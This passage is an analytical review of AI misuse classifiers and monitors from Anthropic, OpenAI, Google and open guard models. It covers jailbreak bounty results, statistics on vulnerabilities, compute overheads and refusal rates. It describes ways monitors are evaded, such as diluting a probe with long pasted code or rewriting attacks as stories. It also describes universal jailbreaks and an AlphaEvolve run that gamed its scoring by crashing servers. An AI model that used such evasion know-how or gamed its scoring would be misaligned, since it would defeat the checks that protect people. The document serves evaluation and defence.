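The questions differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one at half detail, but only four answered the hardest. A different choice of ten questions could easily have given a different result.

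Many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that many answers in the high-scoring reports contained the rubric's key terms but not enough context for anyone to act on. One answer covered 8 of 12 topics, while a helpful-only answer covered 10, but the researchers judged the first less useful for causing harm. They concluded that the evaluation, not the classifiers, appeared to be the weakest part of the system.

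This means the raw scores probably understate how well the prototype worked. It also makes the bounty a weaker test, because participants trying to raise their scores were not looking for truly dangerous answers. They had little reason to, since an answer with half the detail earned the full payment for a question.

The researchers also estimated what the results mean for somebody following a long procedure. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% with half detail. Using the best participant's record, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail. The average chance of completing a step is then

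0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

| Steps in the procedure | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |

Sharma and colleagues report that with 50 steps, the classifiers cut an attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 100,000. This figure is the median of their simulations, not the average. The result depends mostly on the number of steps. With ten steps, the classifiers cut the chance of success only eightfold, and with 50, the attacker would usually fail even without them. Their model also does not allow the attacker to retry a failed step. The researchers rightly call it illustrative.

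### The tested system was not the cheap one

Red-teamers spent all of those hours attacking the prototype, whose 44% refusal rate made it hard to jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues tested the lower-compute chemical-weapons system only automatically, with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers.

That is a large improvement, but a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to the classifiers as a person can. The 4.4% also means that about 440 prompts succeeded, for only ten questions. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts at one question would have an 89% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and dozens of blocked requests might attract attention. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report says the company runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts.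 No single way of disguising a question worked for all ten, which is also somewhat reassuring.

#### The public challenge

People attacked classifiers with the narrower scope in Anthropic's public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for clearing all eight levels and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak.

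Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one. It decided that the other two jailbreaks did not meet its criteria, although they had also drawn detailed answers to all eight questions.

The company estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, but this counts only those who passed at least one level. In total, 13,960 people tried the system and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The challenge therefore produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or in more than 10,000 hours if participants who passed no level are included.

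Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them after spotting an attack. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could keep trying for months rather than a week.

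The grader, a Claude model, mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and the company regraded the two participants who had stopped at the last level.

#### The two-classifier design at a low refusal rate

The last-generation system in the 2026 paper kept the two-classifier design, covered all CBRN weapons and refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found four jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each, that got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail.

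Participants found no universal jailbreak when this design refused 44% of traffic, and found four when it refused less than 0.1%. The refusal rate may not explain the whole difference, because the guarded model, the questions and the rewards also changed.

### Vulnerability counts in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compare their four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get more than five of eight questions answered at half detail. They divide the count by the number of queries the attackers sent, since some systems received more attacks than others.

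These counts are small enough for chance to matter a great deal. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and each count is compatible with a range of underlying rates. The last column gives exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
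|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production-grade system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. The last-generation and production-grade systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production-grade system received 22.2% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of turning up in the production-grade system. The probability that it would have at most one of the 14 is

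0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

This is a one-sided p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. At the last-generation rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average. Finding one instead is encouraging but not very surprising. If they had run twice as many queries and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, two in 396,000, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

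The same calculation gives p-values of 0.25 for the exchange classifier and 0.11 for the cascade, each compared with the last-generation system. The p-value for the cascade compared with the production-grade system is 0.51, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either of those two.

The evidence of improvement is a little stronger for the three newer systems combined. All three are exchange classifiers, which judge replies in the context of their prompts. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000, a difference with a p-value of about 0.045. That result is less convincing because the systems were pooled after the results were known, but exchange classifiers probably are harder to beat, since researchers designed them to fix a known weakness.

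The Poisson intervals understate the uncertainty because the discoveries are not independent. One skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities. Query count is also an imperfect measure of effort, since someone with a script can send thousands of poor attempts and lower the apparent discovery rate. The production-grade system received about 114 queries for every estimated hour of work.

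Cunningham and colleagues also left out queries from users whose refusal rate was 5% or less, to exclude people who had joined for free access to the model. This is reasonable, but it makes the denominator depend partly on the classifiers' own decisions.

### Differences between the campaigns

The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much when comparing the last-generation system with the exchange classifier. The 2025 work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers, since safety training alone lowered the success rate of a sample of attacks only from about 16% to 14%. But Sonnet 4.5 is a later model, and better safety training may account for some of the production-grade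 system's result.

The bounty terms also changed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme with rewards of up to $25,000, in which participants attacked classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme ended in May 2025, and the participants moved on to Opus 4. The last-generation results probably come at least partly from this programme.

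For the cascade and the production-grade system, the researchers made several further changes:

- They replaced four of the eight questions.
- They gave participants the old questions with their rubrics.
- They raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the helpful-only detail.
- They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

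Some of these changes should help attackers, especially the sample rubrics and the larger top prize. But the lower payment for partial success gave participants less reason to report an attack that answers six of eight questions, even though such an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability. The new questions could matter more than these changes, because more than seven times as many reports in the first bounty succeeded on the easiest question as on the hardest. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the later systems faced an easier or a harder test.

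### What the tests cost, and what an attacker would need

The first bounty cost Anthropic about $20 per estimated hour of attack, and the public challenge, with $55,000 in prizes, cost about $15. This is very cheap for security testing, though it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programmes. Anthropic pays mainly for successes, so an hour of testing costs less as the classifiers improve. It has not published the total payments for the 2026 campaigns, but even a maximum reward of $35,000, spread over the 1,736 hours people spent attacking the production-grade system, would come to only about $20 an hour. The bounties therefore show what people will attempt for a chance at a few tens of thousands of dollars, and a government or well-funded group could spend far more.

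The published results also rest on different standards of success:

| Test | Pass mark for one answer | What the headline result counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty | Half of the helpful-only score | Reports that answer all ten questions |
| 2025 automated test | A quarter of the helpful-only score, with a further check | Individual prompts that succeed |
| Public challenge | Enough overlap with an unguarded model's answer | Jailbreaks that pass all eight levels and that Anthropic accepts as universal |
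| 2026 campaigns | Half of the helpful-only score | Attacks that answer at least six of eight questions |

Nine reports answered at least seven of the prototype's ten questions, so even the prototype had vulnerabilities by something close to the 2026 standard. The wording also varies within the 2026 paper. Cunningham and colleagues write that no jailbreak answered all eight questions on the production-grade system at half detail. For the cascade, they say only that no jailbreak answered all eight at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. This claim is weaker because it would still be true if one of the cascade's five vulnerabilities had answered every question at half detail.

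The hours that successful participants reported are the most useful figures for judging how much effort an attacker needs. The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. The production-grade system's single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These figures exclude most participants, who never succeeded.

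Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. That comparison favours a system with only one discovery. If discovery times varied at random around an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 discoveries would typically take only two or three hours, even if the classifiers were equally strong.

The production-grade system may well be much stronger than the 2025 demonstration, but 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is too short a test to establish that. If attackers found one every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public challenge, they would still find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time.

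More skilled attackers have also succeeded where the bounty participants did not. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, although finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier.

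## What OpenAI, Google and open guard models disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use two-stage monitors, and both have published error rates for them. They have said much less about how often these monitors block real users. Open guard models are public, so anyone can measure their errors, but their developers have no single service whose traffic they could report on.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

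OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards on a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which company policy requires extra safeguards. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The monitor works in two steps:

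1. A fast classifier decides whether the text is about biology.
2. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through the case in writing before giving a verdict, decides which category of biological threat the response belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

The reasoning model checks for help with making weapons and for practical help with designing, growing or deploying any self-replicating biological agent. The second category includes some vaccine research. General scientific explanations are allowed.

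The first stage of Anthropic's cascade checks for harm, while OpenAI's checks whether the conversation is about biology. To get past OpenAI's first stage, an attacker has to hide the topic itself, which is probably harder than making the conversation seem innocent. But every student's biology homework also goes on to the stage that uses more compute.

OpenAI reports recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate, and precision, the share of flags that are correct:

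| Monitor | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample that resembled production traffic, so its figures can help estimate how much traffic reaches the second stage. With a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, the classifier flags about 1.3 conversations (0.960/0.737) for every one that is about biology. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of traffic that is about biology, but if it were 5%, about 6.5% of traffic would go to the reasoning monitor.

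The reasoning monitor had a much harder test, made up partly of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher than the 83.8% it scored there. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the examples were harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated from the monitor's precision. For every 1,000 harmful examples, the monitor would catch 838 and wrongly flag 457 harmless ones. If the test had 1,000 harmless examples for every 1,000 harmful ones, the false-positive rate would be 46%, and if it had 10,000, the rate would be 4.6%.

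The monitor is a second layer of protection after the model's own training, which produced safe responses to 87.9% of the difficult prompts in one test. If the monitor caught 83.8% of the rest, about 2% of all the difficult prompts would get through. The true figure could be higher, because a jailbreak that defeats the training may also be good at defeating the monitor. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both layers moderately robust but warns that sophisticated users may well get past them more often than the test prompts did.

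#### Red teaming of the agent

OpenAI had 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety attack an early version of the system. They sent in 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The participants chose which conversations to submit, so 16 out of 179 is not an attack success rate.

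Two outside groups also tested the safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI says it patched them all. The institute could read the policy text and the monitor's reasoning, which gave it an unusual advantage. OpenAI doesn't report hours or queries for the institute's tests or for its own 16 participants, so readers can't calculate a discovery rate like those in Anthropic's 2026 paper.

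FAR.AI also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still considered this more robust than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal the model's intent. In Anthropic's security incidents, however, a monitor caught far fewer problems when it could read Claude's reasoning. Reading the reasoning probably helps a monitor when the model has identified a request as harmful, and misleads it when the model has been tricked into treating the request as harmless.

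OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help despite the safeguards, using quizzes about two biological weapons agents. On one quiz, participants scored 50.5% with ChatGPT agent, compared with 44.7% without any language model. On the other, they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a modest one.

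### Up to 16% of total compute

OpenAI's clearest statement about compute overhead is one sentence in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its announcement of two open guard models. The sentence reports that the share of total compute spent on safety reasoning had been "as high as 16%" in some recent launches.

The compute goes to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy together with the content and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model, whereas Anthropic has to generate new data and retrain its classifiers. But processing the policy and writing out the reasoning takes more compute than producing a score.

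It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI spends 16 times as much on safety as Anthropic, whose production-grade system adds "roughly 1%". The two figures measure different things:

| | Anthropic's 1% | OpenAI's 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | The guarded model's compute | Total compute |
| Harms covered | CBRN weapons | Not stated; the tool's uses include biology, self-harm, images and video |
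| Method | A probe, then a classifier that gives a score | Often small classifiers, then a model that reasons in writing |
| Type of figure | An estimate for one model's traffic | The highest share among several unnamed launches |

The difference in denominators is the easiest to correct. If the total behind OpenAI's highest figure, 16%, includes the safety reasoning itself, the overhead relative to all other compute is 16/84, or 19%. Conversely, Anthropic's 2025 overhead of 23.7% is 19.2% of total compute. With only this correction, OpenAI's highest figure is close to that of Anthropic's first classifiers rather than its latest ones.

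The other differences are harder to adjust for. An overhead of 19% could come from a reasoner that uses 19% as much compute as the guarded model and checks all traffic, or from one that uses nearly twice as much and checks a tenth of it. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. The 16% may therefore describe the first weeks of a launch rather than normal operation. It is also unclear whether "total compute" covers only running the models.

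To reduce overhead, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content the reasoner checks, and in some cases runs the reasoner alongside the main model to avoid delaying the reply. It uses this approach for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI treated both the agent and gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning model, as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

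OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three models, each with safeguards adapted to its abilities. Two of them, Sol and Terra, were the first to have what OpenAI calls activation classifiers, which use the guarded model's activations and do the same job as Anthropic's probes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how activation classifiers work in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check runs, then either blocks or resumes it. Pausing stops further text from reaching the user during the check, but it also delays replies to harmless users whose conversations trigger it.

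OpenAI kept the two-tier monitor for all conversations and extended it to cybersecurity. The first tier combines topic classifiers built on activations with an updated version of the older kind of classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoner. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant conversations and their misses were independent, both would miss 0.16%. The reasoner would have to check more harmless conversations, but it could still clear them.

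OpenAI says Astra's reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Outside results reveal more about the whole system. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran *BioTIER*, the biology test on which the two strictest Claude models refused over a fifth of the safe prompts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

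| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 65.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 78.2 points |

Astra was much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but it also refused nearly five times as many safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on *BioTIER* show a difference of 72.7 points, and it refused far more prompts of both kinds. The tests may not have used identical prompts and grading, so Astra's lead is uncertain. The results also combine refusals by the monitors with refusals by the model itself.

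OpenAI shows more directly how much its cybersecurity restrictions hinder professionals, by comparing standard access with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted configuration for approved defenders. Astra's completion rate on requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is real, was 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attacks to test a system's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

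#### Attacks on Astra

Better training may also leave less for the monitors to catch. Without production safeguards, Astra resisted 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI generated the attacks to beat earlier models. Half came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise those attacks.

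One part of the automated red teaming of the full system used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip and excluding the compute for the attacking models. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $200,000 to $400,000, several times what Anthropic paid participants in its first bounty programme.

These searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which consider how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI does not report with this result how many hours the companies spent or how many attempts they made, so it is hard to tell how much effort the system withstood.

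OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for misbehaviour by Astra itself. It mentions the monitor's "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has published the most technical detail about probes, though only for one kind of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because they closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work and ordinary programming. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

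Anthropic's 2026 probe uses activations from every layer, while Google's probes use activations from only one layer, halfway through the model. Activations from one layer take up little enough space that Google's researchers could save them and reuse them in each experiment. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, 41 of which were attacks spread over several messages.

#### The problem of very long prompts

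A probe scores each token, then combines those scores into one. Ways of combining them that work on short prompts can fail on very long ones. The long test prompts were mostly computer code and averaged over 900,000 tokens, the length of several long novels.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ exp(q · y_j) × (v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j), summed over all tokens j

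Here y_j stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has processed them. The learned values v determine how harmful a token seems, and q determines how much that token counts toward the score. The full design adds up several such scores, called heads.

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with a weight of 1,000, and every other token has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request has 99% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it has 10%, because the small weights of the harmless tokens add up. An attacker could therefore hide the request by pasting in a lot of code.

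Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

The researchers' selected probe is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The length of the surrounding text can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token usually has less effect than it would alone. The table compares the designs on long prompts:

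| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score for each head (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
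| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The ten-token design needed only short training examples.

The second row uses the moving average from Anthropic's 2025 post on re-use, but the result is weak evidence against Anthropic's approach. Google's researchers tuned their training for larger probes, and in a separate test their linear probe did much worse than a standard linear method from earlier research. They also didn't test a probe that, like Anthropic's later one, uses every layer.

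The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for better probe designs. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently found the idea of taking the highest score. Its best probe performed about as well as the researchers' own. In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote attacks so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

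#### Which detector is best

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* ranks the detectors by a weighted average of nine error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Lower scores are better, and Flash scores 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%.

In an earlier version, a false alarm counted 50 times as much as a missed attack. The researchers changed the weights because the old ones led to extremely high rates of missed attacks. With the old weights, the probe wins by 0.88% to 1.32%. In places, the paper still describes its best probes as better than the language models, which fits the old results but not the main ones. Whether a probe can replace a language model therefore depends partly on how heavily a company weighs false alarms against missed attacks.

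Combining the probe with Flash gives the best results. Google's cascade uses the probe's result if its score is very low or very high, and Flash's result if the score falls between two thresholds. Anthropic's production-grade system instead sends the exchanges with the highest scores to a second classifier, which can still keep a harmless user from being blocked if the probe's score is not too high.

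The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper says the most accurate setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix puts the share at about 3%. If all prompts were equally long, those shares would cost about a twelfth and a thirty-third as much as Flash alone. Either share would be consistent with a fiftieth if that figure refers to a cheaper setting or if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. The researchers warn that the error bars for most settings overlap.

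The researchers say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, so Google has good reason to run a second check before blocking anyone. The paper gives no refusal rate for the deployed system and covers only prompts, not replies.

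### Open guard models

Anyone can download an open guard model, inspect its weights and test it on their own data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces one such family, which the Chinese company Alibaba released under a licence that allows free use. The models have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and come in two versions. One generates a verdict on a complete prompt or reply, while the other scores a reply after each token, as Anthropic's first output classifier did.

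Qwen3Guard can label text safe, unsafe or "controversial". A homework app for children could block controversial text and a medical forum could allow it, without either having to retrain the model. Outsiders can also use the model in their own work. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of the safety of Arabic language models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version that generates its verdicts as text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models let any developer use the approach behind Safety Reasoner with a policy of their own. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes them as fine-tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models, with no additional biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI gives the exact sizes of the originals, which use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the guard models with Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking:

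| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | Absent | Absent | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Absent | Absent | 79.8% | 81.0% |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If both are 82.9%, the model misses about one harmful example in six, and about one flag in six is wrong. The smaller guard model did as well as the larger one on both tests, so a developer could reasonably choose the cheaper model. But both tests measure general moderation, so they are weak evidence of whether either model could stop a determined attacker seeking a nerve agent.

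OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform a model that reasons directly from a policy. This supports Anthropic's decision to generate large training sets for a few severe harms. Reasoning from a policy makes more sense for a new harm with few examples.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from published model sizes. If gpt-oss-safeguard-20b processes a 1,000-token policy and a 2,000-token conversation, then generates 300 tokens, it needs about 24 trillion operations, at two operations per active parameter per token. The smallest Qwen3Guard, processing only the conversation, needs about 2.4 trillion. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so outsiders would have to guess it to make the same estimate for a Haiku classifier.

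Attackers can download open guard models too, then test thousands of prompts on their own computers and see every score without risking the loss of an account. An operator that uses an open guard for severe harms would do well to fine-tune it privately or add a second detector.

### What each developer publishes

The table compares Anthropic's papers with the safeguards sections of OpenAI's two system cards, its post on safety reasoning, Google's paper on probes and the open guard releases. Where a figure is missing, the company may still have measured it. OpenAI, for example, says its public summaries leave out details that could help attackers.

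| Developer | Data method | Model sizes | Overhead | Production refusal rate | Red-team counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed steps; finished datasets absent | Model names and some ratios; parameter counts absent | 23.7% in 2025; roughly 1% in 2026 | 0.05% of queries | Hours, queries and successes |
| OpenAI, internal monitors | Outline only | Absent | Up to 16% of total compute in some launches | Absent | Submissions and successes for ChatGPT agent; most hours absent |
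| Google, Gemini probes | Sources and sizes of datasets | Probe designs; size of Gemini absent | About a fiftieth of the cost of Flash; share of Gemini's total compute absent | Absent | Error rates on automated attacks; human counts absent |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Outline only | Exact, with weights | No single figure, but users can measure it | Absent | Absent from the release post |

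## What outsiders can infer about models and servers, and what is withheld

The compute a classifier needs depends on the models and servers around it, so Anthropic's papers on classifiers also reveal something about how the company runs Claude. The papers state some facts and readers can calculate others, but they can't calculate the facts that would interest a competitor most.

### What the papers state

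Prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens that Anthropic's servers process, according to the post on re-use by Cunningham and colleagues.

The servers also cache prompts, so the results of an exchange classifier's computation on the prompt stay stored while Claude writes. Cunningham and colleagues don't say in the main text of the 2026 paper how long the server keeps these results afterwards, although assumptions about caching can change an overhead estimate severalfold.

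Classifiers score replies as they stream, either after every token, as in the design by Sharma and colleagues, or in batches. The main text of the 2026 paper doesn't specify the batch size or whether the server holds each batch back until the classifier has scored it. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much harmful text a user could see before the reply stops.

Anthropic also has unreleased language models smaller than Haiku, which it used in the last-generation system and the cascade. It is unclear whether Anthropic trained them for this work or already had them for something else.

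The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used activations from all of the model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the production-grade probe on Sonnet 4.5 also uses every layer, but it probably does, since using fewer layers gave worse results.

An all-layer probe would be hard to run as a separate service, because it would mean sending so much data to another machine. In the paper's Gemma example, the probe reads 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is 377 kilobytes per token, or about 7.5 gigabytes for an exchange of average length. But because the probe computes a weighted sum, the chip that runs a layer can multiply that layer's activations by their weights and pass on a single number. Anthropic probably does something similar, which would make the probe part of the software that runs Claude. Each new Claude model also needs its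 own probe, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

### What readers can calculate

The published ratios are enough to work out how much compute each guard system uses relative to the others, as in the reconstruction of the 3.5% figure. They can also reveal how much traffic a cascade escalates. If the first stage uses r times as much compute as the second stage would use on all traffic, and accounts for a share s of the cascade's total, the escalated share is

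f = r × (1 − s) / s

With r = 1/3 and s = 0.77, f is 0.0996, or about 10%. Cunningham and colleagues also report the 10% directly, so the formula is a check here. It would be more useful if a company published r and s but withheld f.

Outsiders can also use the escalated share to estimate how compute would change with traffic. Nearly all the compute in the production-grade system goes to the second stage, so if a popular chemistry puzzle doubled the escalated share from 5.5% to 11%, classifier compute would roughly double too. Anthropic presumably keeps spare capacity for such cases.

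### The size ladder

The most detailed information about relative model sizes is in the post on re-use. Cunningham and colleagues compared five models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, labelled XS to XL, with several methods that reuse the largest model's computation. They list the compute for each as a percentage of the largest model's:

| Detector | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| XS classifier | 0.6% | Approximate |
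| S classifier | 2% | Approximate |
| M classifier | 9% | Approximate |
| L classifier | 25% | Approximate |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Approximate |
| Mean and moving-average probes | 0.1% | Illustrative |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Illustrative |

The team withholds the true compute overhead "for commercial reasons". It depends on confidential details of the largest model's design, so the last two rows are only illustrative.

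The percentages for the separate classifiers are ratios, so outsiders cannot infer absolute sizes from them. If the largest model had 100 billion parameters, the others would have roughly 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 billion. If it had 400 billion, they would have 100, 36, 8 and 2.4 billion.

The 25% for the L classifier is also easy to confuse with the post's figure for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raises inference costs by about 25%. The Haiku figure evidently comes from list prices, so it doesn't show that Haiku is a quarter of Sonnet's size.

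#### Why one layer's cost is sensitive

A retrained copy of one layer adds about one layer's worth of compute. In a model with L layers of equal size, that is a fraction x = 1/L of the model's compute, so anyone who knows x can calculate L. A true overhead of 2%, for example, would mean about 50 layers.

If the printed 4.25% were all spent on one layer, the model would have 23.5 layers, which is impossible. But the method also adds a question to the end of the prompt, which the whole model has to process. If this takes 3% of the model's compute, as it does for the suffix probe, 1.25% is left for the layer, which would mean the model has 80 layers.

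Another part of the post suggests that both answers are wrong. The team retrained 1, 2, 4, 8 and more layers, "up to half of the model's layers", and the largest number it reports results for is 16. If 16 is no more than half, the model has at least 32 layers. If the team stopped there because 32 would have been more than half, the model has fewer than 64. The team may have used "half" loosely, so this is only a hint, but it fits the warning that 4.25% is a stand-in.

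The number of layers still doesn't reveal the number of parameters, which also depends on the model's width, d, the number of activations per layer for each token. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

parameters = 12 × L × d²

With 48 layers, a width of 4,096 gives about 10 billion parameters, and a width of 12,288 gives about 87 billion.

A competitor who knew the number of layers, L, could calculate the model's width, d, from the true compute overhead of a probe. A probe on one layer needs 2d operations per token, while the model needs about two operations per parameter, so the probe adds a fraction of 1/(12 × L × d). Suppose a company published that a retrained layer adds 2% and a probe adds 0.0000208%. A competitor could calculate that the model has 50 layers, a width of about 8,000 and about 38 billion parameters. This is probably why the team replaced these two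 figures in particular with illustrative ones. The calculation would fail for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a competitor might know or guess that too.

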